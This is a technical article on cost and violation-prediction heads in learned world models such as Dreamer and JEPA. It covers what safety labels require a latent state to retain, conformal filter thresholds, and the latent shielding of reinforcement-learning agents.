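# Cost-Prediction Heads and Constraint Supervision in Learned World Models

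## World models, latent states and cost signals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the program that steers a robot, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some agents learn only from real experience, while others also learn a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to an action, and use it to try out behavior before the robot moves. A camera produces far more numbers than such a model can usefully predict, so another network, the encoder, first compresses the observations into a short vector called the latent state, or latent.

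Since about 2021, researchers have added an output to some of these models that predicts cost or safety violations, trained on records of what went wrong. A model trained to predict collisions may also learn to track the objects a robot can collide with, or it may learn only enough to match the recorded collisions.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulate a maze in which an agent pushes a ball through corridors with fixed walls. The maze also contains a block whose position changes between runs but not during them. The ball's sensors report its position and speed, but only the camera image shows the block. The safety predicate is a yes-or-no condition on the true state of the maze, in this case whether the ball is touching a wall or the block. The violation label is the value, safe or unsafe, that the logging software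 attaches to each step in the training data. The label can differ from the predicate, for instance when the software checks for contact only at the end of each step and misses a bump in the middle.

Retention means that the latent keeps enough information to distinguish states where the predicate holds from states where it does not. A filter that has to stop the ball in time must predict whether the next push will cause contact, because detecting contact once it has happened is too late. That prediction depends on the block's position.

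### Reward, cost and a limit

The usual formal frame for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, probabilities for the next state given the present state and action, and a reward $r_t$ at each step. The constrained version adds a cost $c_t$, which the environment returns separately from the reward, and a limit $b$. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, write the two totals for a policy $\pi$ (the rule by which the agent picks actions) as

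$$J^R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad J^C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big],$$

where the discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later steps count for less. The agent should maximize $J^R$ among the policies with $J^C \le b$. With several kinds of danger there are several costs, each with its own limit.

In the maze, the ball could earn a reward of 1 at the goal and a cost of 1 for every step in contact with the wall. A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward, but would then have to decide how many goals a collision is worth, and the agent would still collide whenever the extra reward exceeded the penalty. Limiting the cost separately avoids having to choose that penalty. However, the limit applies to the average cost, so when $b$ is above zero, a policy that hits the wall in some runs can still be admissible. Only $b=0$, with a cost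 that is never negative, rules out contact (except for events of probability zero).

He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, use a simpler signal. They assume a labeling function that indicates at each time step whether the true state violates a formal safety specification, and they compare it to a second reward function with a binary output. In both formulations, the agent receives a number or a bit that doesn't identify a block, so the agent has to infer from its observations what the costly time steps have in common.

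### The recurrent state-space model

A single camera frame does not show how fast the ball is rolling or what is outside the picture, so a useful latent has to retain information from earlier frames. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced the recurrent state-space model for this purpose. The model became the core of Dreamer, a family of agents that learn behavior inside their own world model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third generation, in which each time step runs as follows.

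1. A recurrent network updates a deterministic state from the previous step, $h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1})$, where $a_{t-1}$ is the last action. The new image plays no part yet.
2. From $h_t$ alone, the dynamics predictor gives a probability distribution $p(\hat z_t\mid h_t)$ for the stochastic state. This is the prior.
3. The encoder takes the new observation $x_t$ as well and gives a second distribution, $q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)$. This is the posterior, and the model draws $z_t$ from it.
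4. From the pair $(h_t,z_t)$, a decoder reconstructs the observation, and smaller networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

Everything downstream uses the pair $(h_t,z_t)$ as its latent state. The 2018 paper explains that the state has two parts because a purely deterministic state cannot represent several possible futures and has errors that a planner easily exploits, while a purely random one has trouble retaining information over many steps. The split also ensures that information from the current image reaches the decoder only through the sampled $z_t$, so it cannot be copied there directly.

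When the agent imagines a future, there is no new image, so the model skips the encoder and draws each $\hat z_t$ from the prior. A network that predicts costs along an imagined path therefore depends on the encoder to have put the relevant information into the latent and on the dynamics to carry it forward.

Training minimizes a sum of three terms,

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}+0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{rep}}.$$

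The prediction loss $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$ is large when the model gives low probability to the true observation, reward or continuation flag. The other two terms use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}=\max\big(1,\mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p]\big),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{rep}}=\max\big(1,\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)]\big).$$

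The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats its argument as a constant. $\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}$ therefore moves the prior toward the posterior, which trains the model to predict, while $\mathcal L_{\text{rep}}$ moves the posterior toward the prior, which trains the encoder to discard information the model cannot predict. The floor of 1 nat (about 1.44 bits) removes the gradients of both terms when they fall below it.

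The block's position is new in every run, so the prior cannot predict it at the first step, and encoding it in $z_1$ increases the KL term. If the block is equally likely to be in any of seven cells, the increase is about $\ln 7\approx 1.9$ nats. After that, $h_t$ can store the position and the prior can predict it, so the increase disappears. If the latent omits the block, the decoder reconstructs every frame incorrectly. In theory, the loss therefore favors keeping the block, as long as it covers enough pixels to matter. Hafner and colleagues describe the same tension in practice, noting that earlier models needed a strong KL penalty in visually complex 3D scenes and a weak one in games where single pixels can decide the outcome.

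They also ran an experiment that is relevant to any extra prediction head. On 14 tasks, they blocked either the gradients from reward and value prediction or the gradients from reconstruction, so that only the remaining signal could shape the latent. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. The experiment measured task scores with a reward and did not directly measure retention or costs. Still, it is a reason for caution about how much predicting one extra number per step can change a latent that whole images already shape.

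The recurrent design now has alternatives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists variants that replace the recurrent network with a transformer, and Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap give Dreamer 4 a new objective and architecture in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Latent shielding and SafeDreamer, the two best-known designs with a safety output inside the model, both use a recurrent network.

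### Models that never reconstruct the image

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) has no decoder. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains one with two loss terms. The first is the squared distance between the predicted next latent and the latent that the encoder computes from the actual next frame, $\|\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\|^2$. Alone, this term allows a useless solution called collapse, in which the encoder maps every image to the same vector and the prediction error is zero. The second term prevents collapse by pushing the distribution of latents toward a Gaussian with equal spread in all directions.

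Spread-out latents can still leave out information that a controller needs. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* for linear systems with unstable modes, which are directions of the state along which small disturbances grow until a controller corrects them. They split the state into an unstable part and a stable part whose next value does not depend on the unstable one. If the encoder keeps only the stable part and rescales it to a standard Gaussian, the prediction error is zero and the anti-collapse term is at its minimum, but the latent contains nothing about the unstable part, which the controller needs most. The proof shows that such a solution exists, not that training will find it. However, in two small examples, one of them a linearized pole on a cart, the trained model learned a badly misaligned unstable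 direction and the controller failed.

To fix this, they add another loss, which trains a network to reconstruct the sequence of actions from the first and last latent of a short window. If the reconstruction is exact and the actions vary enough, the encoder cannot discard any direction of the state that the actions can reach within the window. This helps with the ball, but the guarantee does not extend to the block because the pushes do not move it.

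### Three paths for the gradient

A safety head attaches at the same point as the reward predictor. It takes the latent, and sometimes a proposed action, as input and outputs a cost or a probability of violation. Huang and colleagues decode cost from $(h_t,z_t)$ in this way, and He and colleagues add a violation loss to the world model's observation, reward and KL losses. The head's effect depends on which weights its gradient reaches.

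In joint training it reaches the encoder. Write $\phi$ for the encoder's weights and $w$ for the weight of the safety loss. Each update then follows

$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal L_{\text{world}}+w\,\nabla_\phi \mathcal L_{\text{safety}},$$

and the safety labels can in principle alter what the latent contains. They compete with everything else in the first term, and the planner has to live with the result, because it uses the same latent.

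The second term is missing with a post-hoc classifier. The designer trains the world model, freezes it, and then fits the classifier to its latent states. A better classifier may extract more information from those states, but no classifier can distinguish two situations that have the same latent state and the same proposed action.

The remaining option is to train a separate encoder on the safety labels alone, so that only $\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{safety}}$ updates it, and to leave the world model and its planner unchanged. This second encoder reads the original observation, so it can recover information that the world model's encoder dropped. As Mootz and colleagues point out, it cannot recover information that the observation never contained. All three designs fail if the camera does not show the block.

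### Probes and conformal thresholds

To find out what a latent contains, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the frozen latent. The term comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), where the probes are linear and a stop-gradient keeps them from affecting the network under study. A post-hoc safety classifier is technically a probe with a practical use. Maes and colleagues use probes on a task in which the agent pushes a block toward a target. A linear probe's estimates correlate with the truth at 0.986 for the block's location and 0.902 for its angle. A small nonlinear network raises these to 0.999 and 0.990, so the latent contains information about the angle that the linear probe misses.

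A high probe score may reflect memorization by the probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews work in which probes did well on randomly assigned labels, which they can only have memorized, and nonlinear probes were more prone to this than linear ones. He also stresses that a probe shows only correlation, so the network may never use the property that the probe finds. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also distinguishes information that can be decoded from information that a model depends on. The objection about correlation matters less for a safety head that reads the latent directly, because the head only needs the information to be readable. It matters more for the planner, which may not use a block that a probe can locate.

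Conformal calibration answers a different need. A filter gives each proposed action a danger score and refuses the action if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$, and someone has to choose $\tau$. Take $n$ unsafe actions that played no part in training, compute their scores, and fix the share $\delta$ of unsafe actions that the filter may wrongly accept. Then set

$$k=\lfloor \delta(n+1)\rfloor$$

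and let $\tau$ be the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ scores. Mootz and colleagues use 598 unsafe actions and $\delta=0.02$, so $0.02\times 599=11.98$ and $\tau$ is the 11th smallest score. The reason it works is a matter of ranks. If a new unsafe action comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the joint order, and it falls below $\tau$ with probability at most $11/599$, or 1.8%.

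The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration scores and the new score would not change their joint distribution. A planner that chooses actions deliberately can break this condition if the calibration actions were random. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets and over all kinds of hazard, walls and block together. It holds even if the score is useless. A filter that scored actions at random would meet the 2% limit by refusing about 98% of all actions, including safe ones, so meeting the limit is no evidence of retention. The share of safe actions that the filter refuses is more informative, although a poorly trained classifier can also raise it.

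With these tools, we can test two things about a safety head. The first is whether a classifier can read the predicate from the latent. If two scenes have the same ball and the same push, but the block is in the way in only one of them, their latents must differ enough for the classifier to tell them apart. The second is whether the classifier still works on violations unlike the recorded ones. If every collision with the block in the training data happened in the left corridor, a head can fit all the labels by treating that corridor as dangerous, and it will then classify as safe a push that drives the ball into a block on the right.

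## What a violation label can and cannot require of a latent state

If the encoder maps the two maze scenes, one with the block in the way and one without, to the same latent state, the safety head must give both the same prediction and cannot fit both labels. Joint training passes the gradient of this error back to the encoder, which is the reason to expect the encoder to keep information about the block. The mathematics of the label loss supports this argument, but it also shows that the loss only requires the latent state to keep enough information to predict the label.

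### The lowest loss a safety head can reach

Let $Y$ be the violation label, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and let $Z$ be the latent. Suppose the head outputs a probability $p$ and trains with cross-entropy, so that its loss on one step is $-\ln p$ if the label is 1 and $-\ln(1-p)$ if the label is 0. If a share $\eta$ of the training steps with latent value $z$ are violations, the head's average loss on those steps is

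$$-\eta\ln p-(1-\eta)\ln(1-p).$$

The derivative with respect to $p$ is zero at $p=\eta$. The best possible head therefore outputs $P(Y=1\mid Z=z)$, the violation rate among steps with that latent. Some loss remains wherever this rate lies strictly between 0 and 1, and its average over all latent values is the conditional entropy

$$H(Y\mid Z)=H(Y)-I(Y;Z).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the loss of a head that ignores the latent and always outputs the overall violation rate. The mutual information $I(Y;Z)$ is how much the latent can lower that loss. The data determine $H(Y)$, so the encoder can lower the loss only by making the latent more informative about the label.

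If the two maze scenes occur equally often and share a latent, the best output is 0.5 and the loss on each scene is $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. With separate latents, the loss falls to zero. In general, merging two latent values raises the loss when their violation rates differ and leaves it unchanged when they are equal. The label loss can therefore require the latent to determine only the probability of a violation given the observation, which takes just one bit if the observation determines the label.

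An imperfect head's loss exceeds $H(Y\mid Z)$ by the KL divergence between the true violation rates and the predicted ones, so $H(Y)$ minus the head's loss is a lower bound on $I(Y;Z)$. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses this bound to estimate how much an encoded observation reveals about safety, with a linear probe on trajectories that the encoder never trained on. A low loss on fresh data is good evidence that the latent contains information about the label, but a high loss is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the head may have failed to extract the information.

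### What the sensors leave out

Joint training cannot make the latent more informative than the sensors. Write $O$ for everything the encoder has received so far, including earlier images. The encoder computes $Z$ from $O$, so anyone who has $O$ learns nothing more about the label from $Z$, and $I(Y;O,Z)=I(Y;O)$. The chain rule for mutual information splits the left side into $I(Y;Z)+I(Y;O\mid Z)$. The second term is never negative, so

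$$I(Y;Z)\le I(Y;O).$$

By the data-processing inequality, the latent $Z$ cannot contain more information about the label than the observations it is computed from. This also holds when the model samples $Z$ at random, as long as the randomness is unrelated to the label. If a camera cannot show whether an opaque bottle is full, training on spill labels cannot add that information to the latent. When Kim and colleagues trained a camera-only model to reconstruct thermal images as well, their estimate of the model's information about the label did not rise.

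Labels can still teach an encoder which visible details matter. For example, an encoder may ignore a slight color change in melting wax until it is trained on labels that depend on it. The inequality limits only what the encoder can extract from a given set of observations. Since $O$ includes past observations, the inequality does not prevent a model with memory from representing a block that left the picture twenty frames ago.

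### Unrecorded states and shared labels

The label loss is an average over recorded steps, so the encoder could assign any latent to a state that never occurs in the data without changing the loss. Suppose no training run places the block in the right corridor. An encoder that always keeps the block's position then has the same loss as one that discards it only when the block is in the right corridor. Which of them training produces depends on the architecture and on how the optimizer runs. An encoder that has learned to locate the block in six cells may well generalize to the seventh, but the label loss does not require it to.

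The data might instead show the block in the right corridor but never a collision with it. Reconstruction can then train the encoder to keep information about the block, because the images contain it. The labels add no training signal for this, since they are all "safe" whether the corridor is blocked or empty.

Violation labels also don't require a latent to distinguish predicates that always share a label. Touching a wall and touching the block both produce a 1, so a latent that merges the two kinds of contact has no extra label loss. This is harmless for a filter that brakes in both cases. But if the designer later allows the robot to push the block aside, the old latent may not distinguish the allowed contact from the forbidden one, in which case no new classifier on top of it could recover the distinction. Separate labels for walls and block would have penalized the merger from the start.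 Likewise, if a cue such as the corridor predicts every recorded label, a latent that keeps only that cue already minimizes the label loss.

### How much the label is worth

Even where the label loss favors retention, the gain can be very small. Suppose 1% of steps are violations. A head that knows only this rate has a loss of

$$H(Y)=-0.01\ln 0.01-0.99\ln 0.99\approx 0.056\ \text{nats per step},$$

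so perfect prediction can save at most 0.056 nats. Now suppose that nine tenths of the violations are wall contacts and that the latent already identifies all of them, because it contains the ball's position. Block collisions are the other tenth, 0.1% of all steps. Among the 99.1% of steps without wall contact, their rate is $0.001/0.991$. The loss that remains is

$$-0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.991}-0.990\ln\frac{0.990}{0.991}\approx 0.008\ \text{nats per step},$$

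and this is the most that adding the block to the latent can save. Knowing the walls has already removed 86% of the label loss.

The reconstruction loss is on a different scale. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) introduced the second version of Dreamer, which models each pixel value as a Gaussian with unit variance, so its reconstruction loss is half the squared error, summed over all values, plus a constant. A color image of 64 by 64 pixels has $64\times64\times3=12{,}288$ values. If they range from 0 to 1, an error of 0.003 in every value, less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image, adds about as much loss as the whole 0.056 nats. The block's 0.008 nats correspond to an error of about one eighth of the range in one color channel of a single pixel.

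Training can lower both losses if the latent has room, so these totals do not show that reconstruction drowns out the label. The relevant comparison is how much the same piece of information reduces each loss. If a block covers 5 by 5 pixels and differs from the floor by 0.5 in every channel, leaving it out adds $75\times\tfrac12\times0.25\approx9.4$ nats per frame to the reconstruction loss. That is more than a thousand times the reduction available in the label loss, so reconstruction should preserve the block with or without labels. The label matters more for a hazard that is barely visible. Encoding a distant wire that changes one pixel by 0.05 in each channel lowers the reconstruction loss by about 0.004 nats, half as much as it would lower the label loss at the same rate of collisions.

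In principle, even a rare violation is worth encoding despite the KL penalty. A code that stores only the label carries at most 0.056 nats per step. Hafner and colleagues give the representation loss a weight of 0.1, so with a well-fitted prior the code adds at most 0.0056 nats to the encoder's KL penalty and reduces the label-prediction loss by ten times as much.

In practice, a head may still fail to learn rare events. Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023), in *DreamSmooth*, found that the reward head of DreamerV3 missed most of the hard-to-predict rewards on four sparse-reward tasks. One task was Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game that is deterministic and fully visible to the agent, so missing information cannot explain the failure there. They attribute the failure to timing. Under squared error, predicting a reward of 1 one step late gives an error of 1 for the missed step and 1 for the false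 alarm, while predicting 0 throughout gives a total error of only 1. Cross-entropy penalizes uncertain timing less severely, because the head can minimize its expected loss by spreading probability over several steps. A collision would then appear as a run of low probabilities, which a threshold of 0.5 would miss. However, the experiments concern rewards and did not measure what the latent retained.

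The 1% rate is also only an example. In the maze data that Mootz and colleagues filled with random pushes, 16.8% of the logged actions are unsafe. At that rate, perfect prediction can lower the log loss by up to 0.45 nats per action.

### Class weights

A common response to rare violations is to multiply their loss by a factor $\kappa$. The best output for a latent with violation rate $\eta$ then becomes

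$$p=\frac{\kappa\eta}{\kappa\eta+1-\eta}.$$

When 1% of steps are violations, weighting them by $\kappa=99$ gives both classes equal total weight. Perfect prediction then lowers the loss by 1.37 nats per step instead of 0.056. Adding the block to a latent that already has the walls lowers it by 0.33 nats instead of 0.008, so the block's share of the total rises from 14% to 24%. A larger weight on the whole safety loss, such as the factor $\beta_c$ that Huang and colleagues put on their cost term, strengthens the label relative to the images but leaves the block's share at 14%.

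So class weights can substantially change the size of the incentive, but not which distinctions have value. The new output still increases with $\eta$, so latents keep their order from safest to most dangerous, and two latents with equal violation rates can still merge without increasing the loss. An unrecorded state still has zero weight, and the sensors provide no additional information. A class weight also cannot favor the block over the walls, because both have the same label. Weighting them differently would require a log that records what the ball hit.

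The weights also mean that the output is no longer the probability of a violation. With $\kappa=99$, a latent where 1% of steps are violations gets an output of 0.5, so the designer has to set the filter's threshold separately.

Lee and colleagues tested a method similar to class weighting. They drew each training sequence with probability one half from the sequences that contained a sparse reward, and otherwise from all the data. On RoboDesk, a set of robot manipulation tasks, this improved DreamerV3, but the agent learned more slowly than with their own method, which spreads each reward over neighboring time steps. Imbalance was therefore only part of the problem. A similar result is likely for a collision label with uncertain timing.

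### Detecting a collision and foreseeing one

Huang and colleagues' cost term is $-\beta_c\ln C(c_t\mid s_t)$, where $C$ is the cost head and $s_t=(h_t,z_t)$ is the model state at the same step as the cost. By then the encoder has processed the image from step $t$. If that image shows the ball against the block, the head only has to detect a visible contact.

An encoder minimizes the cost loss if it stores the ball's position and speed and one more bit, which is 1 during contact and 0 otherwise. But just before a collision the bit is 0, as it is when the corridor is empty, and the latent doesn't encode the block's position, so a filter that relies on this latent brakes too late. Minimizing the head's loss makes $H(Y_t\mid Z_t)$ small, while a filter needs a small $H(Y_{t+1}\mid Z_t,a_t)$, where $a_t$ is the proposed action.

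In a Dreamer-style model, the dynamics loss encourages foresight. Once $z_t$ contains a contact bit, the prior has to predict that bit from $h_t$ before the new image arrives. If the prior gives contact a probability of 1% and contact occurs, the KL term on that step grows by $-\ln 0.01\approx4.6$ nats, well above the floor of 1 nat. The gradient flows through $h_t$ to the encoder at earlier steps, and the encoder can reduce the loss by storing the block's position before the impact. The cost head and the dynamics loss can thus produce foresight together, although neither does so alone. The incentive is no larger than before, since the average gain from predicting the bit cannot exceed the label's entropy. The representation loss also works against this incentive, though at a tenth of the weight.

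A designer can avoid this detour by changing the label. Mootz and colleagues label an action unsafe if the ball touches anything during the five pushes or the braking that follows, and their predictor reads both the latent and the action. If the latent does not distinguish the blocked corridor from the empty one, the label loss rises before any contact. The latent needs to support prediction only up to the end of the braking, and only if the camera shows the necessary information. Kim and colleagues use "estimation gap" for cases where observations do not reveal a present violation, and "prediction gap" for cases where a failure is visible once it happens but observations do not allow a reliable forecast.

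### States that share a latent

Averages can hide individual failures, so it helps to look at single states. Write $s$ for the true state, $g(s)$ for the observation it produces and $E$ for the encoder, so that $\Phi(s)=E(g(s))$ is the latent. The fiber of a latent value $z$ is the set of all true states that the encoder maps to it:

$$\Phi^{-1}(z)=\{s:\Phi(s)=z\}.$$

If the model has memory, $s$ must include the history that the memory depends on. In the maze, an encoder that drops the block puts all states that differ only in block position in one fiber. Mootz and colleagues call a fiber contaminated for an action $a$ if $a$ is safe in some of its states and unsafe in others.

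No function of the latent and the action can correctly classify every state on a contaminated fiber. Let $r(z,a)$ be any rule that accepts or refuses, and take two states $s$ and $s'$ on the fiber such that $a$ is unsafe from $s$ and safe from $s'$. Since $\Phi(s)=\Phi(s')$, we have $r(\Phi(s),a)=r(\Phi(s'),a)$. If the rule accepts, it is wrong about $s$, and if it refuses, it is wrong about $s'$. Randomizing doesn't remove the error, because a rule that accepts with probability $q$ is wrong about $s$ with probability $q$ and about $s'$ with probability $1-q$, and these sum to 1.

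The result makes no assumption about how the designer obtained $r$, so it covers a post-hoc classifier of any size, a safety critic, and a monitor that compares the model's predictions with the latents that follow. A counterpart to the data-processing inequality also holds. If two states produce the same observation, they lie on the same fiber for every encoder, so only a better sensor or a longer memory can separate them.

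Fibers can be contaminated even when the label loss is low. Suppose that on every fiber one visit in ten thousand ends in a violation. The best head then has a loss of only 0.001 nats per step, but every fiber is contaminated, so a filter that must never accept an unsafe action would have to refuse every action. Later work therefore measures the mixing directly, by counting the safe actions that share a region of latent space with unsafe ones (the overlap) or by measuring how far safety can fall within one fiber (the fiber defect).

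A model can predict a latent state accurately even when that state omits information needed to detect a violation. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) describes a cart that balances a pole on a track extending 2 m to each side of the center. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular velocity but drops the cart's position and speed. Without friction, the pole's motion depends only on its own state and the applied force, so a model can predict this latent exactly. Two runs start with the same pole angle, one with the cart at rest in the center and the other with the cart at 1.5 m and moving outward. Their latents and actions are identical, but the first cart leaves the track after 9.0 seconds and the second leaves at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. A monitor that receives only latents and actions could not tell at 1.8 seconds which cart had left the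 track. The violation labels would differ at that moment, so a jointly trained safety head would have a loss that the prediction error does not include. Because this encoder receives the full state, the gradient of that loss could in principle train it to keep the cart's position.

### The induced latent safe set

A cautious designer could trust only those latent values that no unsafe state shares. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, define this set formally. Let $\mathcal S$ be the set of safe true states and $\mathcal S^c$ the set of unsafe ones. Encode every unsafe state, collect the resulting latent values, and keep all the others:

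$$\mathcal S_z=\big(\Phi(\mathcal S^c)\big)^c.$$

The induced latent safe set contains only latent values that no unsafe state maps to. If $\Phi(s)$ lies in this set, then $s$ must be safe. The converse fails because a safe state is excluded if even one unsafe state has the same latent value. The set therefore usually covers only some of the safe states.

The maze shows how much the set can shrink. Suppose a state is unsafe if the ball is touching a wall or the block, and the encoder omits the block. The latent of a ball in the middle of a free cell stays in the set, because no block in a neighboring cell could touch the ball there. The latent of a ball near the border with another free cell leaves the set, even in runs where that cell is empty, because the latent would be the same if the block were just across the border. For the pole-only encoder, the set is empty. The cart can be off the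 track at any pole angle, so every latent value belongs to some unsafe state.

Lutkus and colleagues use the set $\mathcal S_z$ to extend a guarantee from the latent model to the real system. They take a barrier function $b(z)$, which is nonnegative only on latents inside $\mathcal S_z$, and a controller that keeps $b$ from decreasing faster than $\alpha b$ in the latent model, for some $\alpha>0$. The permitted rate of decrease approaches zero as $b$ does, so the model never leaves the region where $b\ge0$. If the real system deviates from the model by at most $\gamma$ at every state in the relevant domain, and the slope of $b$ is at most $L$, then $b$ can fall below zero by at most $L\gamma/\alpha$. The guarantee holds if the larger region $b\ge-L\gamma/\alpha$ lies inside $\mathcal S_z$. With $L=1$, $\gamma=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the margin $L\gamma/\alpha$ is 0.1. For the pole-only encoder,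 $\gamma$ and the margin are zero, but $\mathcal S_z$ is empty and so cannot contain the region.

A trained safety head does not give the designer $\mathcal S_z$. Its output is low where few recorded steps were violations, whereas a latent value belongs to $\mathcal S_z$ only if no unsafe state maps to it, recorded or not. The bound $\gamma$ is likewise a maximum over a whole domain, while training minimizes an average error over the data. Computing $\mathcal S_z$ requires a description of all unsafe states. Such a description is feasible for two simulated vehicles that must not collide, one of Lutkus and colleagues' examples, but much harder for a robot that observes a kitchen only through camera images.

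## Latent shielding: a violation head inside the world model

A shield checks every action an agent proposes and replaces those that could lead to a violation. Classical shields need a formal safety specification and a model of every part of the environment relevant to that specification. With both, a designer can prove that the shielded agent never breaks the specification. But somebody has to write the model by hand, and for a camera-guided robot this is no easier than describing all of its unsafe states.

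Bounded prescience shielding (BPS; Giacobbe et al., 2021) replaces the handwritten model with the agent's training simulator. Before each action, the shield runs the simulator a few steps ahead and searches for a path without violations. In the worst case it has to try every path, so its horizon is short (five steps on Atari games), and it can miss a violation that becomes unavoidable before it falls within that horizon. The shield also needs the simulator at run time.

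In the same year, He and colleagues replaced the simulator with the agent's own world model and called the result latent shielding.

### How the shield decides

He et al. train Dreamer jointly with a violation head that classifies each latent as safe or unsafe. They give violations a weight of 3 in the cross-entropy, so a well-fitted head outputs 0.5 where a quarter of the recorded steps are violations. When the policy proposes an action $a$, the shield proceeds as follows.

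1. The world model applies $a$ to the current latent and continues to a horizon of $H$ steps, taking further actions from the policy with some added noise.
2. The violation head reads each of the $H$ imagined latents. If it classifies any of them as unsafe, the whole future counts as unsafe and $\Lambda_n=1$. Otherwise $\Lambda_n=0$.
3. After $N$ such futures, the shield overrides $a$ if

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Lambda_n>\epsilon.$$

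To find a replacement, the shield checks the other actions until it finds one with a safe imagined trajectory. If there is none, the agent acts at random. On the grid tasks described below, $H$ was 2 and $N$ was 20. The threshold $\epsilon$ fell from 0.5 to 0.125 over training according to the text, but the hyperparameter table lists 0.15. At 0.125, three unsafe futures out of 20 trigger an override, and at 0.15 it takes four.

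The training algorithm also penalizes the policy by replacing the reward with a fixed negative number at each step where a violation occurs or the shield intervenes, so that over time the policy proposes fewer unsafe actions. Because the shield intervenes based on predicted violations, a false alarm trains the policy to avoid a safe action.

False alarms are most likely early in training. If the untrained head classifies every state as unsafe, the shield blocks exploration, and the head is never trained on the data that would correct it. He and colleagues therefore introduce the shield gradually. On the grids, the shield was off for the first 10 episodes, on in every third episode until episode 20, on in every other episode until episode 30, and always on after that. In the first 100 episodes on a fixed grid, agents with this schedule consistently received more reward than agents without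 it.

### Results on two tasks

In the first task, an agent crosses a grid to reach targets and must avoid red squares. It sees the whole grid as a 64-by-64-pixel color image, and each episode lasts 500 steps. He and colleagues compared latent shielding with unshielded Dreamer, Dreamer with BPS, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the average cost without learning a world model. They trained five agents with each method. The table gives the average number of violations per test episode and the average total number during training.

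| Agent | Fixed grid, test | Fixed grid, training | Generated grids, test | Generated grids, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent shielding | 0.30 | 1,262 | 4.50 | 14,018 |
| Unshielded Dreamer | 2.25 | 2,306 | 33.7 | 15,309 |
| BPS | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CPO | 13.43 | 16,455 | 19.60 | 18,705 |

The generated grids are the more relevant test of retention. On a fixed grid, the red squares never move, so the violation head can store their positions in its weights and needs only the agent's position from the latent. When the layout changes, the latent has to encode at least which squares near the agent are red. Test violations fell by a factor of 7.5 on both fixed and generated grids, and the shielded agent also earned more reward than unshielded Dreamer and BPS.

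Latent shielding made the finished agents safer on the generated grids but barely changed the number of violations during training. The training averages differ by 8%, and the standard deviations are 1,852 for the shielded agents and 4,686 for the unshielded ones, so five agents of each kind are too few to establish a difference.

The second task puts a car on a straight road that ends at a cliff. The agent observes its distance and speed directly, and at each step the controls may stick and repeat the previous action. With a sticking probability of 0.1, neither the shielded agent nor unshielded Dreamer went over the cliff at test time, but the shielded agent earned less reward (8.57 against 10.76). With a sticking probability of 0.5, latent shielding had 0.18 test violations per episode, compared with 0.22 for BPS and 0.54 for unshielded Dreamer. The small advantage over BPS is hard to interpret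 because the standard deviations are about five times the averages and BPS had to round every action to one of four values.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the violation loss on the encoder. Unshielded Dreamer lacks the violation loss, but it also lacks the shield and the extra punishment, and either of these can reduce violations even if the latent stays the same.

### Better pictures of unsafe states

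He et al. also compared the agents' world models. They gave the latent-shielded, unshielded and BPS agents the same starting image and ten actions, then decoded the latents that each model predicted. Judged by eye, the latent-shielded agent's model did best and predicted all ten frames accurately. They suggest that the violation loss may encourage the model to capture violation states accurately, and that the BPS agent may have had difficulty representing unsafe states because it never entered one.

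The evidence for the first explanation, that joint training improves retention, is weak. It consists of a visual comparison of decoded frames, without an error measure or a probe. The red squares are large and visible in every image, so training the encoder for reconstruction already strongly favors keeping them. The reward head's gradient could also have produced the same improvement, because the grid task subtracts 40 from the reward for entering a red square, even for unshielded Dreamer, and latent shielding adds its own punishment.

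The second explanation is plausible for BPS, whose training data contain no violations. It can't explain why the shielded agent's model also looked better than unshielded Dreamer's, since unshielded Dreamer entered more unsafe states on both kinds of grid. The violation loss might explain that difference, but so might chance or the different paths the two agents took during training.

One could test this directly by training two world models on the same recorded steps, letting the violation gradient reach the encoder in only one of them, and then probing both latents for the red squares. If the squares were as visible as they are here, the two models would probably score about the same.

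### A working shield stops collecting violations

The agent collects its training data while the shield is running, so violations that the shield prevents never enter the data. As the shield improves, the violation head has fewer unsafe examples to learn from.

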